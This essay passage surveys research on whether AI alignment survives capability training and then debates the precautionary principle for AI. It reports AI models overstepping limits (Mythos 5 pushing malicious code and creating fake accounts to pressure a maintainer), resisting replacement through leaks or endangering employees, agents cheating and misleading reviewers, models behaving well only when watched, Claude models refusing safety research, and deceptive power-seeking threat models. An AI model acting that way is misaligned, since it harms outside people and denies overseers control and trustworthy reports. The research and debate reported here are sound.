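### A new skill and a bad habit

Pope wanted someone to pair a capability advance with an alignment technique and measure the interference. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues came fairly close to doing this. They trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find the largest number that divides two others. In some of the examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct.

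The model got better at arithmetic, including a related operation that wasn't in the examples. It also started flattering users, confirming their wrong answers even when it had given the right answer to a plain question. It did this most on mathematics, but also on capital cities and medical advice.

The team then tested ways to teach the model arithmetic without the flattery, using a limited supply of good examples, such as the model correcting a user who named the wrong capital. Adding these to the training wasn't enough, because the model learned the examples but didn't generalise from them. Giving them much more weight prevented the flattery, but the model lost some of its new skill. The best of the seven methods the team compared across its experiments was a simple penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on the good examples, though this also involved a trade-off. Good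 examples also tended to protect only against failures on similar subjects.

This shows that capability training can damage alignment, but not how often it does. Azarbal and colleagues picked data they expected to cause trouble, rather than picking at random as Pope suggested. They say a researcher could have seen the problem by reading the data. Their results on flattery also varied a good deal from run to run.

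Others have since reduced the trade-off. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) describes a method that separates the part of each training update that affects safety from the part that teaches the task. It cuts the loss of alignment by 40–50% compared with a standard method. The paper concludes that there is no fundamental trade-off, but removing about half of the loss is weak evidence for that. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that temporarily strengthens the unwanted trait during training, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. This gave a better balance than earlier methods that relied on prompts or penalties. Pope expected ordinary engineering to fix problems of this kind, and so far it has partly done so.

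In their second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues reproduced a more alarming effect, called emergent misalignment, by training another small model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful medical advice. Betley and colleagues had found this effect in 2025, when a model trained only to write insecure code started giving severely misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

Training a model against its own beliefs might simply break it, and a broken model can look misaligned on almost any test. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) checks for this in models trained this way on material about Brexit and Germany's cannabis law. The models kept their general knowledge, but they scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than models trained on the truth about the same subjects. They also complied with more harmful requests after the training on Brexit, though not after the training on the cannabis law.

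So a model can keep most of its abilities while its alignment gets worse, as Soares's prediction requires. But training on falsehoods made these models less aligned, whereas Soares predicts that growing ability will make alignment fail.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

If narrow training in bad behaviour can spread to other situations, perhaps narrow training in good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good attempts. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

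The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9 points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three tests.

A stricter version used only conversations about health. That model beat its comparison on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test uses coding problems that can't be solved honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated. The score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement, though the model still cheated often. In a separate check, the team kept a broad set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good traits. The significant gains vanished, so the improvement came from rewarding good traits.

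They also tried to undo the training by teaching models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Test | Fall without the earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

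Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on good traits. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of it might have made the good-traits model's behaviour harder to change.

Two of their other findings are reasons for less optimism. Recent models are still relatively weak at accepting correction, the trait Soares expects to fail. Across OpenAI's models, a good score on one alignment test only weakly predicts a good score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.1, so if there is a general trait of being aligned, the tests measure only a little of it.

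Developers can also try to influence how a model generalizes before they show it any examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability explanation went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

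Both sides can use this result. The same conversations produced two different AIs, which supports Sabien's argument that many different AIs fit the same data, but the researchers chose which one they got.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on more serious misbehaviour. In the test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. Before the new training, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54%. They trained both models on documents that explained how the models should behave and why, then on short example conversations, and the rates fell to 5% and 7%. Training on example conversations that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

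Explaining the reasons for the rules also helped. Models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding explanations cut this from 20% of cases to 2%, while adding an equal length of more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. But with enough example conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Li and colleagues warn that the method's advantage might not last through heavy training in reasoning.

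OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, gives grounds for that worry. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that choose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. Then it gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and no safety training.

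The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on stories about good AIs and the version trained on stories about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of all three versions didn't differ significantly. On one benchmark, the version trained on the bad-AI stories behaved better than the one trained on the good-AI stories. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that both kinds of story may make alignment more salient to a model and so help it learn good conduct later.

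Capability training mostly erased the good lessons, which a pessimist could cite, but it mostly erased the bad ones too. In the conversation tests, alignment scores improved during that training on everything except a blackmail scenario. If capability training generally weakened alignment, those scores should have fallen. However, OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, and it may have been too small.

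The two midtraining results are compatible. Li and colleagues used documents that explained principles and followed them with examples of good conduct, while OpenAI used stories and did no alignment training afterwards. Either difference could explain why only one method worked.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether AI could fix alignment failures itself. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

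Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one. Ideas from experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of whether each generation of AI can help align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. The weaker system did improve the stronger one, but they were only two points apart on an index of capabilities (156 against 158),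 and people already knew how to measure the failures involved.

The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Mostly they reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer who checked their plans. None of the methods the team reported came from these 39 attempts.

The study did not test whether the repairs survive a long period of further training on other tasks, which is where OpenAI's experiment found trouble. Chen and colleagues also point out that an agent can't work on a failure for which no benchmark exists, and that some failures may appear only after days of independent work. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which give quicker feedback. Bushnaq makes much the same argument, but Chen and colleagues make it even though their own experiment succeeded.

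### Claude Mythos 5 and newer models

Experiments on small models show what training can do, but evidence of how well companies' actual methods work comes from incidents with the strongest models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

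In July, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. In ten of the 122 runs, an AI took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, with the company's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

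Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models.

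The incident supports Soares's refusal to be reassured by good answers to moral questions, since Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then do the opposite. It also shows that a clean result on one kind of test is little evidence about another, because sabotaging safety research and attacking strangers are different failures.

The incident should move people's estimates by different amounts, depending on what they expected. In the earlier example, bad behaviour had only a 5% chance if alignment was going to last. Few optimists would accept that number for incidents like this one, because they expect developers to make mistakes, notice them and correct them. If such an incident is 30% likely when alignment will last and 40% likely when it will later fail, it lowers a 50% estimate that alignment will last only to 43%.

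Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether better training explains the improvement, because models now often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being watched would get the same results.

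Other measures were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model behaved better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in conversations about tracking and surveillance. As an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic left its overall rating at "low".

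### The best case for optimism, and Hubinger's reply

An optimist can point to two results besides the fact that models usually behave well. Training on health conversations reduced cheating in code, and short chats combined with an explanation of principles changed what a model did when it faced replacement. Both results look like the pull toward people's goals that Soares said was missing.

Emergent misalignment, which pessimists often cite, fits this reading too. If good and bad conduct both come in broad bundles, developers need to instil the good bundle and preserve it, which they can do without foreseeing every situation. The experiment with bad medical advice suggests that good training may help preserve good conduct. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5, whereas people who expect alignment to erode gradually as capabilities grow should have expected them to behave worse.

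None of this proves that alignment has an attractor as strong as the one for capabilities. A little bad medical advice can also pull a model toward bad behaviour, and the weak correlation between alignment tests suggests that good traits are only loosely bundled. Anthropic and the institute also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5.

Hubinger accepts most of the good news. He expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires them to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out, because nobody has yet met the problems that would make it hard.

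One of those problems is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. When he wrote, in late 2025, people could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, so they could correct the model. Another is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons. He says developers have met that problem only in an easy form. The misaligned models they caught wrote their bad reasoning openly, and invented scenarios were enough to elicit it. This is a little less comforting after Mythos 5, because Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like the ones it gave could make models harder to monitor.

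Early in 2024, Hubinger had set out three ways in which such a problem could become catastrophic, and had given each a probability:

- Training a large enough model to predict text might make it misaligned without any further training (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning might accidentally select a misaligned character from the many that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might produce an agent that seeks power and pretends to be aligned (20–25%).

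He has since cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because developers built much larger models and the problem didn't appear. If we take the midpoint of each range, the cut implies that he treated this experience as evidence of about 2.6 to 1 against the danger. Good behaviour ought to count in this way, because the theory was that the problem might appear as models grew.

He doesn't make a similar cut to the third estimate, because he thinks developers had hardly begun the training it concerns. Training a model to run a business for months, for example, would reward it for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. A model with long-term goals of its own might then behave well during training to protect those goals. If it did, training would no longer push those goals to change, because the model would already be getting good results.

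Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. But it lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Good behaviour has therefore shifted the tactical burden on some claims. Anyone who says that alignment training teaches a model nothing beyond its examples now has to explain the results on health conversations and the email test. There is still no comparable result to support the claim that alignment will survive long training on real-world goals. Hubinger wants researchers to produce such a failure deliberately in models built for study before companies run into it in their products. In those models, researchers would know what had gone wrong and could check whether a remedy works.

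## Do the stakes put the burden on the builders?

Nobody has shown whether alignment will survive long training on real-world goals, and companies keep training more capable systems. Many people think that, until this is known, the size of the possible loss determines who must prove what. Their reasoning comes mostly from environmental policy, where it is called the precautionary principle.

### A weak version and a strong one

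The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Under this principle, a government can't reject an AI safety law merely because nobody has proved that alignment will fail, but it can still reject the law because it would cost too much or wouldn't work.

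Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists went further at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from SEHN, the environmental health network that convened the meeting, records their complaint that existing rules gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them. Their statement calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under this strong version, the public has to show only that there is a threat, and an AI company then has to show that its system is safe.

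A company that must show its product is safe doesn't necessarily have to show it with certainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent usually has to prove safety only up to some threshold, though critics often assume the standard is certainty. Soares doesn't want certainty either, and calls the search for provable safety guarantees silly. Moving the burden also changes what people find out, because a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it, while one whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look for problems.

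### Does the strong version forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version gives no guidance because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A moratorium on advanced AI, for example, could delay medical treatments, and its proponents can't show that nobody would die as a result. A principle that forbids the AI company to proceed therefore also forbids the moratorium and every half-measure in between.

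Sunstein thinks people miss this partly because they dislike a loss far more than they like an equal gain. A person killed by an AI system would be a loss, but a person who dies of a cancer that AI could have cured seems part of the way things already are. He doesn't object to spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, but he wants regulators to count the risks on every side.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. He starts from maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule. Offered a choice between a gamble that pays 7 or 6 and one that pays 15 or 5, it takes the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of paying 15. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

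- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept
- the threats are realistic

The third condition holds for AI if extinction is a possible outcome, and the first roughly holds. Soares and his critics have been arguing about whether the fourth holds. The second fails for anyone who hopes for a great deal from AI, such as a patient with a fatal disease. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends maximin for AI without requiring the second condition. But he also allows that regulation might be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, a comparison maximin doesn't permit. In a later article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein accepts that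 people sometimes can't assign probabilities and that AI may be such a case. He still thinks maximin makes most sense when following it means giving up little.

Gardiner's version may therefore be trivial, since everyone would accept a precaution against catastrophe that required almost no sacrifice. Steel makes this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and offers a different solution, keeping the precaution in proportion to the threat. He judges this by two tests. "Consistency" requires that the rule recommending a precaution not also recommend against it, and "efficiency" favors whichever of two consistent precautions requires less sacrifice.

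The rule "ban anything that might possibly cause human extinction" contradicts itself. It would ban advanced AI, but it would also forbid enforcing that ban, because governments might have to enforce it against a country with nuclear weapons, and that might possibly start a war that ends in extinction. The rule "restrict anything that credible scientific evidence suggests could cause human extinction" can support licensing without this contradiction if the evidence about AI is good enough to count and there is no comparable evidence that a licensing system would start such a war. A government should also choose an efficient restriction. If tests before each stage of training would protect people as well as a ban would, it should require the tests.

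This answers Sunstein, but it requires the pessimists to show that the threat is credible before the builders have to prove safety. Some writers on precaution accept this and divide the burden. The opponents of an activity provide some evidence that it could do serious harm, and its proponents provide information about it to get it approved. This division seems about right for AI. The pessimists then have to prove much less than the failure claim, because a threat can be credible without being likely. The experiments in which narrow training made models broadly misaligned, and the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, probably show a credible threat of serious harm. Whether they show a credible threat of extinction is more debatable.

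Alan Randall, another defender of precaution, adds that a remedy needs less evidence to justify it if it is likely to produce more evidence. That favours compulsory testing over a permanent ban, since people would learn something about the danger from the tests.

### When the loss would be final

In 2014 Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued that threats of total ruin belong in a category of their own. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read maintains that the usual criticisms of precaution don't apply to threats of unlimited harm. Ordinary losses can average out, since a gambler who loses money today may win it back tomorrow, but a gambler who is ruined can't play again. A gamble with a 1% chance of ruin may look attractive if the prize is large, but someone who takes 100 such gambles has a 63% chance of being ruined. If each new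 generation of AI carries a small independent risk of extinction, developers could judge each risk correctly, find it worth taking, and still probably end up destroying everyone.

This is why a large enough profit can't simply make up for a risk of extinction. It doesn't follow that people should refuse to build AI, because AI might also protect humanity from other kinds of ruin. Suppose that other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that advanced AI would cut this to 0.01%. Suppose also that building it now carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction, which ten years of research would reduce to 2%.

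| Choice | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Never build | 9.5% |
| Build now | 5.9% |
| Do ten years of research, then build | 3.8% |

If the research achieved nothing, waiting ten years would raise the total to 6.8%, and building now would be better. If building carried a 20% risk that no research could reduce, never building would be best. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin could support any of the three choices, depending on the numbers.

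### Fifty-fifty

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler argument from the stakes in a footnote to *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website. They say that a reader who can get no further than fifty-fifty on catastrophe already has a "way more than sufficient" reason for an aggressive international response. The main text imagines a reader who has heard both hopeful and frightening stories about AI, settles on a middling chance of catastrophe, and wonders why they don't just call for a ban to be on the safe side. They answer that counting stories is a poor way to predict anything, since a writer could invent hundreds of stories in which exactly eight whales are alive in 200 years, all of them purple. Their own case rests instead on the claim that a good outcome is too narrow a target to hit with present methods.

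The arithmetic supports them, because at a 50% risk the threshold formula favours building only if the benefit would be greater than the loss, and few people would say that any benefit is greater than the loss from extinction. A reader could therefore reject all of Soares's claims about attractor wells and still want governments to act.

The argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Soares explicitly refuses to do that, with good reason. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction were enough to forbid something, an opponent could forbid his treaty by imagining a one-in-a-trillion chance that it would lead to extinction. He and Yudkowsky also don't apply the strong precautionary principle to technology in general. They describe themselves as more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and biotechnology.

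The weak point is the source of the 50%. If the reader reached it by weighing evidence, it can justify a great deal. If it only expresses ignorance, someone else could express the same ignorance with a different number. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" and arrives at a low number. He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, so every specific story about AI is unlikely, including the one in which it kills everybody. He also thinks that people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, published the same year, he put the burden on the worriers, saying they need a more convincing case.

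Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defines the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks what Cowen would say if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone. He then tries three interpretations of Cowen's argument.

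Perhaps Cowen means that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which gives a base rate close to 100%. Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred. But the starship's crew might also want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, and a longer list of possibilities wouldn't make the ship any less dangerous. Or perhaps Cowen means that people should ignore anything nobody has proved. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, and treated this as a reason not to take precautions. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%.

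Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, which is the principle of indifference again. Applied separately to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", this rule gives probabilities that add up to 150%. He doesn't use it to get his 33%, which he says took a lot of thought.

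A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* who was optimistic about alignment made a better objection. Nobody in 1940 could have foreseen everything nuclear power would do to society, but an engineer can look at a particular reactor design and see that it might melt down. The claim that alignment will fail is closer to the engineer's prediction, so doubts about long-range forecasts don't refute it, and it needs the kind of support an engineer would give.

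Alexander's three readings also leave out the most interesting part of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that American dominance is under strain and an era of slow technological change is ending, so people face radical uncertainty whether or not they build AI, and may as well gain something by building it. This is a claim about what would happen if people didn't build AI, and any argument for precaution depends on a claim of this kind.

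It also explains an apparent contradiction in Soares's views. His loose standard for a "safe" AI allows almost a 50% chance of mass death, but the book's website treats fifty-fifty odds as an emergency. The loose standard makes some sense if somebody is about to build a superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and the alternative is a system even more likely to kill everyone. Treating those odds as an emergency makes sense if governments can stop everybody from building one. Cowen doubts they can, pointing out that countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization.

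### What a strict burden could cost

Even if governments could stop everybody, people would die during the delay. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in 20, each year of delay would mean 3 million deaths it could have prevented. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points, which is a small reduction. But if AI could prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would have to cut the chance by 0.75 points, and a 20-year moratorium would have to cut it by 15. On those assumptions, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should oppose the moratorium even if it would remove the risk entirely. People who also count future generations will accept much longer delays.

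Strict controls would also give governments a great deal of power. Officials would have to inspect data centres and decide who may train what, and a government that kept the strongest systems for itself could become very hard to remove. Cowen thinks the worriers are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain. This objection is especially strong against pessimists, because they believe AI will be enormously powerful, which would make a monopoly on it more dangerous.

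But leaving everyone free to build has a similar problem. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment alone won't make superintelligence safe, because armies, criminals and cults could use the same methods to build systems that serve their own purposes. He expects conflict between such systems unless one organization comes to dominate the others. If he is right, a company could not show that building a system was safe just by proving that the system was perfectly aligned.

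Controls that bind only some developers could let their rivals get ahead. Cowen sees no case for waiting and getting what he calls a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. This is a good objection to a burden that falls only on American companies, but a weaker one to a burden that falls on everybody, unless he is also right that international agreement is hopeless.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, question whether AI calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades and thinks the world is on track to handle the catastrophic risks, though work remains. He advises governments to encourage the spread of AI and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand whatever goes wrong. Their paper of the same name adds that confining AI to a few trusted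 companies would create single points of failure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But they think precautionary rules need a stronger justification than other rules, because they restrict people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. The justification must be stronger still, in their view, when a less restrictive remedy is available.

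Their view fits most of the history of technology. Nielsen, who disagrees with them about superintelligence, grants that people usually allow an innovation and fix its problems as they appear, and that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of successes. But this works only if people have time to react. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects which are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down could weaken defences against hostile countries.

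Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but forecasters have neither past AI extinctions to count nor a tested theory to calculate from, so their estimates are little more than intuitions. Tokson replies that forecasters can divide the event into steps that have precedents. AI already beats people at Go, existing systems have pursued goals that nobody intended, and people and invasive species have driven many species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities together.

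Suppose the precedents establish only that each of three steps has a probability between 20% and 80%. Multiplying these puts the chance of all three between 0.8% and 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this is hardly an estimate, but it is useless only to people whose threshold for building falls well inside the range. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%, and almost the entire range lies above it. If the loss would only equal the benefit, the threshold is 50%, and almost the entire range lies below it.

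A political disagreement underlies this argument. As Tokson reports it, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He objects that this would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Like the presumption of innocence, the principle is a default that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. It is most attractive when people risk their own lives. But a company that might cause a worldwide catastrophe risks everyone else's, and those people could reasonably reject its belief that the system is safe.

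### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Governments already put the burden on the builders of many dangerous products. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and airliners and nuclear plants need approval before they carry passengers or generate power. People who want the same rule for AI can point out that it is widely accepted as reasonable for aircraft makers such as Boeing.

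These industries can meet the burden because they have something to measure. A drug company gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands. If 3,000 people take it and none has a fatal reaction, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it kills fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers can't fly a new airliner for billions of hours to see how often it crashes, so they estimate the risk from how often its parts fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers make similar calculations for the pumps and valves in a reactor.

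The first superintelligence would have no track record comparable to a drug's earlier patients or a machine's failure rates. Millions of people may have used its predecessors, but those were weaker, and copies of a single model aren't independent of one another as patients or backup systems are. The first nuclear plants are a closer comparison because they had no record either. Regulators relied on distance from cities, and later on containment buildings, to keep an accident local. Developers can also isolate a new AI, but unlike a reactor, it might try to escape.

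When toxicologists can't test a substance on people, they find a dose that is acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. An AI company could likewise study small models and leave a generous margin before building larger ones. But the toxicologists' method works because less of a poison is generally safer. Soares predicts that an AI will behave well until it changes completely, and nobody knows how wide a margin would guard against that.

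Some critics would regulate particular uses of AI instead. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends rules for specific applications, on the grounds that frameworks built on the precautionary principle suit models like ChatGPT badly. Such rules would work well for an AI that reads X-rays, because a regulator can check its results on patients. They would do little about a system that causes harm before anyone puts it to use, as Mythos 5 might have done during its test.

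The comparison therefore supports putting the burden on AI companies, but it doesn't show how they could meet it. A burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Some people want a ban and should argue for it openly. Those who want a licensing system need to say what evidence would be enough for a licence.

Precaution can justify either rule even if no one has shown that alignment will fail. Soares could therefore persuade governments to put the burden on the builders and still be wrong about the sharp left turn.

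Researchers who forget this may count the stakes twice. Suppose a regulator allows a system to be built only if the risk of failure is below 1%, a threshold that already reflects how terrible a failure would be. If a researcher's honest estimate is 0.5%, the system should go ahead. But if the researcher reports 2% to be on the safe side, the regulator will stop it, and neither of them will know that the decision rested on the added caution rather than on the evidence.

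## What would count as showing it either way?

Lawyers have long called an impossible burden of proof *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof, because someone asked to prove that the devil doesn't exist could search forever without finishing. The problem comes up in patent cases. Suppose a company patents a process for making a product, and a rival starts selling the same product. The patent holder would normally have to show that the rival used the patented process, but it can't see inside the rival's factory. If a court insisted on the usual burden, the rival would win even if it had used the patented process.

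The law has two remedies. A court can shift the burden of proof to the rival by presuming that it used the patented process unless it shows that it used another. Or the court can leave the burden on the patent holder and let the holder inspect the rival's records.

Both sides of the alignment dispute can face a devil's proof, a burden of proof that is practically impossible to meet. Demanding one decides the dispute in advance against the side that must supply it. Pessimists who must produce a superintelligence that has turned on its makers can succeed only when it is too late. Builders who must show that no future system will ever act against its training would have to examine every situation such a system could meet.

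The two remedies help less here than in patent law. Inspection works when the other party holds the missing evidence. An AI company holds records that outsiders lack, but none of them are records of a superintelligence. Reversing the burden would only require the other side to prove something impossible to prove. The only option left is to replace the unprovable claims with ones that evidence could support, and to say how strong the evidence has to be.

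### What Soares would accept

Not all pessimists demand certainty from builders. Soares would settle for a risk of mass death just under 50%, and the threshold greatly affects how much evidence optimists would need to show him. Someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at 95% would need evidence 19 times as likely if the disaster won't happen as if it will to come down to 50%. To come down to 1%, they would need evidence almost 1,900 times as likely.

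He also describes a task, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that an aligned system could complete: put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, then do nothing else. Copying the cells would take great ability, making strawberries rather than something else would show that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards would show that it stays within limits. He offers the task as an illustration of the problem, but it would make a poor licensing test. A system that can build a strawberry cell by cell could probably do a great deal of harm, so nobody should run the test without good reason to expect the system to pass.

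Soares thinks people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it. If so, most of the justification for building a generally intelligent system has to come from an argument made in advance.

### How a safety case is built, and how weakness runs out

Engineers in other dangerous industries already write arguments of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "safety case" for an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. The writer starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that would together establish it, attaches evidence to each, and states the argument's assumptions.

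Suppose a developer's top claim is that a model will not copy itself to computers outside the company. The simplest case says that the model isn't able to:

1. To copy itself, the model would have to complete ten steps, such as finding a password and moving a very large file unnoticed.
2. The developer's tests measure whether it can complete those steps.
3. The model failed the tests.
4. It was trying to pass them.

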